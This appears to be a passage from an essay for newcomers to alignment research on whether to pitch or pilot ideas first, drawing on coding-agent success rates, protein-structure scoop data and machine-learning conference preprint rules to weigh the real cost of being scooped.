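Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, make it more attractive to experiment before asking. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how much OpenAI's researchers gain from them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October 2026 on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to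 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

Suppose a trial experiment contains a three-hour task, and the researcher needs half an hour to brief an agent and check its work. At a 46% success rate, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which is a useful but modest saving. This estimate assumes that the researcher notices when the agent has failed. A newcomer is least likely to notice, and a hidden bug can make a good idea seem to fail or a bad one seem to work. Nanda's guide recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publication if an AI wrote most of the code, and the same caution makes sense before abandoning an idea because of a single negative result.

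OpenAI's researchers also work under unusual conditions. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the heaviest users spend $23,000 a day on agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per researcher had reached a record, but even there, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

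Agents therefore make it easier to find out whether an effect exists, but they help much less with judging whether it matters. A researcher with three promising ideas can now reasonably run a small trial of each before a weekly meeting and bring the results. The mentor then has some evidence of whether each method works, which the first reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment lacked.

### Pitch first, pilot first or go ahead anyway

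Whether to experiment first depends on what could make the project fail and how long it would take to find out. A pilot is a small experiment that a researcher runs before committing to the full project. The time limits below are judgement calls, informed by Nanda's and Perez's habits rather than by any experiment.

- **Just start** if the whole project will take less than a week and its main purpose is learning. A two-line message to a mentor is fine, but there's no need to wait for the answer.
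- **Pitch first** if the first informative result is more than about two days away, or if the main doubt is about prior work, the right baseline or whether the result would matter. Perez treats a month of set-up before the first experiment as a red flag, and a plan like that needs outside criticism more than any other.
- **Pilot first** if the main doubt is whether the thing works at all and a day or two would give a rough answer. Then pitch with the result on the page. If two days go by without any new information, the guide's advice is to seriously consider doing something else.

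A researcher can reasonably go ahead against advice after checking every factual objection and finding that none holds up, so that only a low score, a hunch or a difference in taste remains. Even then, it's wise to commit only one or two weeks at a time. Nanda recommends sprints of that length for early full projects, then switching to something else by default unless the work is going really well.

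Researchers should not go ahead on confidence alone if a reviewer has named a paper that answers the question, or if the baseline has already outperformed the proposed method. If two reviewers independently point to the same concrete flaw, the researcher should assume it is real until a test shows otherwise. Two low scores without reasons deserve far less weight, because a vote of five experts did no better than chance.

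If the steering vector passes its two-day test and the reviewer still rates the idea a 4, the newcomer should ask why. Unless the answer contains a new fact to check, the newcomer should carry on for another two weeks. If the vector fails the test, the newcomer should stop, even if the reviewer now loves the idea.

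## What the risk of being scooped amounts to

The closest paper's first author is probably both the best judge of the steering-vector plan and the person best placed to take it. They already have working code and could run the two-day test before the newcomer finishes collecting drafts. But people use "scooped" for three events, and pitching makes only one of them more likely.

### Theft, coincidence and prior work

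Pitching an idea adds to the risk that someone will take it, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in alignment research. Experienced researchers rarely lack ideas, though. According to *Research Taste Exercises*, someone who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Newcomers' pitches also tend to contain little worth taking. In a comment on Anaeli V.'s *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who reads job applications from AI governance researchers, says that the ideas junior people send him are usually too broad or vague for him to judge.

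In the illustrative example from the start, a pitch gained 28 hours, 60% of projects were sound, and a sound project was worth 400 hours. Even if theft removed all of a sound project's value, listeners would have to steal 28 / (0.6 × 400), or about 12%, of the sound ideas they heard to cancel the gain from pitching. If the reviewer also talks researchers out of one sound project in ten, that threshold drops to about 6%.

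A stranger may be working on the same idea independently. Pitching doesn't cause this, and it can reveal the other project while there is still time to cooperate or change course. But experts don't always know about the other project. Anaeli V. wanted to contribute to AI governance and biosecurity, asked several experts where the gaps were, and picked a question from a list. After defining the scope and mapping the relevant regulation, Anaeli V. learned that somebody at another organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic. None of the experts had known, because the work wasn't public. Publication limits at AI companies make such overlap harder to discover. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that around 2022, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish.

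The third possibility is that somebody published the result before the researcher had the idea. That can feel like being scooped, but secrecy couldn't have prevented it. A pitch or a literature search is the easiest way to find out. Prior publication may be the most common of the three for newcomers. Transformer describes frustration among natural language processing researchers that new interpretability trainees keep rediscovering existing methods.

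### What losing a race costs

The best measurements come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which journals require scientists to upload their structures before publication. The archive keeps each structure hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either can see the other's, both must have finished independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, and counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner and the other as scooped. The winner was hard to predict, and lesser-known teams often beat prestigious ones, so comparing winners with losers gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of being scooped.

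The scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers got 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of that gap came from publishing in less prominent journals. Among papers in the same journal, Hill and Stein found a gap of 4%.

They also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project when a paper in *Science* scooped them. The last column below covers the races most like that scenario, in which the loser was scooped soon after uploading and one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

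| | Scientists' average guess | All races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives an expected citation loss of about 16% using the scientists' guesses, but only about 1% in the most similar races. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic "when they're probably not".

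The 3% underestimates the overall risk because it counts only teams that were scooped after uploading their work. Among projects with usable dates, Hill and Stein found 979 of these late scoops and 1,778 cases in which a rival's structure came out after a team had collected its data but before it had uploaded anything. Their definition also requires nearly identical molecules, so it misses looser overlap that would still upset a researcher.

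The loss grows with the delay. Papers released within a month of each other had no difference in citations, but the gap reached about 50% when the scooped paper came out eight months later. Slow teams may differ from fast ones in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

Newcomers have more reason to worry than these averages suggest. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the loss was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Lesser-known labs also gained less from publishing first. They received only 46% of the pair's citations when they beat a well-known lab, while well-known labs received 65% when they beat a lesser-known one.

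### How far this applies to machine learning

Structural biology is unusually secretive. In the survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication, and most scooped researchers in the data found out near the end of their projects. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, have largely switched to preprints, partly to reduce the risk of being scooped, according to Transformer. A preprint puts a public date on a result within days, and rivals learn about each other sooner.

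The big machine-learning conferences allow preprints. ICLR, for example, lets authors post them before and during review. ICLR 2027 has twelve weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions, and authors who kept their paper private that long would lose most of the advantage of finishing early.

Conference rules also offer some protection to authors who are narrowly beaten to publication. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* treats work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline as concurrent research rather than prior work, unless the two papers share an author. Authors may discuss concurrent work but don't have to. A rival's preprint that appears seven weeks before the deadline therefore shouldn't count against the submission, but if it appears ten weeks before, the authors have to explain what their paper adds. This helps someone who has nearly finished, but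 does little for a newcomer in the second week of a project. Other conferences may set different cutoffs, so it's worth checking their current instructions.

Machine learning projects also overlap less completely. A protein has one structure, and once somebody has described it, a second paper mostly confirms the first. Two teams comparing steering vectors with system prompts would probably choose different models, drafts and prompts, and might well reach different conclusions. Scher reports that some researchers think you "almost never actually get scooped", because projects usually differ in some important way that the later paper can emphasise, though he isn't sure whether he agrees. The exception is a new method tested on a standard benchmark, where a rival can publish almost the same paper.

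The citation loss from being scooped may be smaller in interpretability than in biology, because much of the loss in biology came through journals, and Nanda says people in interpretability care less about peer review than those in most academic subfields. But interpretability moves so fast that being a few months late could hurt more than it does in biology. Nobody can estimate the penalty in interpretability from the protein data alone.

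There is little direct evidence from alignment research and little published advice. Nanda's guide warns newcomers against accidentally repeating finished work, though it says that deliberately reproducing a result is perfectly reasonable. It has no advice on stolen ideas or on what to do when a rival publishes first. His older list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), sent readers to a shared spreadsheet by Jay Bailey, where they could look up existing work on each problem and leave contact details if they wanted collaborators. Bailey's post about it, *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, lists avoiding duplicated work among the spreadsheet's purposes. Nanda said in 2024 that he no longer recommended the 2022 list as a source of problems.

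Anaeli V.'s case is the closest thing to a documented scoop. It differs from the protein races in that Anaeli V. had done only preparatory work and decided that continuing would add nothing distinct. The time already spent was lost, with no finished paper. If the other project had come up in the first conversation, Anaeli V. would have lost almost no time.

### Credit for the researcher, results for the field

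A researcher who is scooped loses credit, but the field still gets the result, and sooner. If both teams finish, the field also gets an independent check. Scher thinks several teams working separately on the same question often improve the overall quality of the work, because they come up with different ideas and emphases. But the field loses the hours spent on the duplicate, which might have gone toward answering another question.

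Fear of being scooped can itself make research worse. Kellogg Insight reports that scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was significantly worse.

You can also learn about your judgement when somebody else publishes your idea. Olah admits that this can be uncomfortable, but calls it "precious feedback for free", because another team has done the months of work to find out whether the idea was any good. He suggests comparing their results with what you expected.

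None of this removes the career risk for a newcomer. Nanda calls public research output the best credential for jobs, PhDs and finding mentors, and somebody with a single project can't fall back on a second paper. ICLR's new quotas add to the pressure. For the 2027 conference, each person may submit only one paper on which no author has ever had a paper accepted at a major venue. A mentor with thirty papers shouldn't assume that a fellow can be as relaxed about priority as they are.

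Employers may mind scooped work less than newcomers expect. When Scher reads applications, he mainly wants to know whether the person has done relevant work successfully. He wouldn't hold it much against a project if similar work came out at the same time, provided the project made a novel contribution and showed no sign of plagiarism. This is one reviewer's view, but it suggests that a nearly complete project is still worth finishing.

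Some people urge secrecy out of concern for safety rather than credit. Tamsin Leake argued in 2024 that almost any idea about AI might do more to help people build dangerous systems than to make AI safe, and that researchers should share such ideas only privately, with alignment researchers they trust. Posting a preprint quickly protects credit but makes this problem worse. Anyone with this worry about an idea should raise it with a trusted mentor before putting anything online.

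### Choices for a worried researcher

The safest people to tell first are a mentor, close collaborators and former fellows whose own projects are different. Their reputations depend partly on how they treat junior colleagues. The researcher can also ask them whether the author of the closest paper is known for treating newcomers fairly. The researcher can't rely on formal protection, because conference rules cover submitted papers and no equivalent rules cover informal conversations. ICML requires reviewers to protect authors' ideas, and NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to use ideas, code or results from a submission until these are public and the author has given permission.

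A reviewer needs to know the question, the baseline and the closest paper, but a pitch can leave out the code, the dataset and any unpublished result that a rival could reproduce in an afternoon. Hill and Stein cite historians who attribute the secrecy of crystallography, the main method for finding protein structures, to high project costs combined with easy imitation once someone has done the work. By the same logic, a striking early result deserves more caution than a question does.

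The most useful question to add to a pitch is "Do you know of anyone else working on this?" Suppose the first author replies that a student in their group started the same comparison last month. The newcomer could offer the 200 drafts with planted errors and join the project, or study only whether the vector makes the model harsher about good work. If both teams are far along, they could agree to publish in the same week. The listener may not know about private projects, so asking people at more than one organisation is worthwhile. Anaeli V. also suggests that anyone who picks a question from a public list leave a dated comment there, so the next reader can ask whether the work is still going.

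Emailing a pitch creates a dated record of the idea without extra work. That record can help settle a disagreement with a mentor or collaborator about who suggested what. It won't prove that a stranger copied the idea, and readers will still mostly credit whoever published first.

If a listener is likely to contribute a lot, offering co-authorship early gives them a reason to help the project succeed. An experienced co-author can also lift the ICLR limit on newcomers' submissions. The offer has to be for real work, since ICML restricts authorship to people who made a significant contribution. ICLR and ICML both stop authors from adding names after the abstract deadline. Adding a co-author also means giving up single authorship, and Scher regards good single-author work as an especially strong signal.

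Once a researcher has a result, a short public write-up protects it better than any precaution taken when pitching. A blog post is enough for a two-day test, and Nanda thinks turning a good post into a preprint takes little extra effort. First-time authors on arXiv, the main preprint server, need an endorsement from someone who has already posted several papers there, so it's sensible to arrange that before a rival appears. The researcher should state plainly in the write-up what they haven't yet checked.

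A researcher who is scooped anyway can still build on the rival's paper, as teams in the protein data did. Teams that were scooped before finishing took 2.1 years on average to release their own work, compared with about four months for teams that had already uploaded theirs. The slower teams used the time to add more structures and study what the protein does, and they were more likely to use a technique that builds on a known structure, such as the winner's. They still got 28% fewer citations than the winners, and the data don't include teams that gave up. In machine learning, a newcomer can do much the same in weeks by running the rival's code and testing a case the rival left out.
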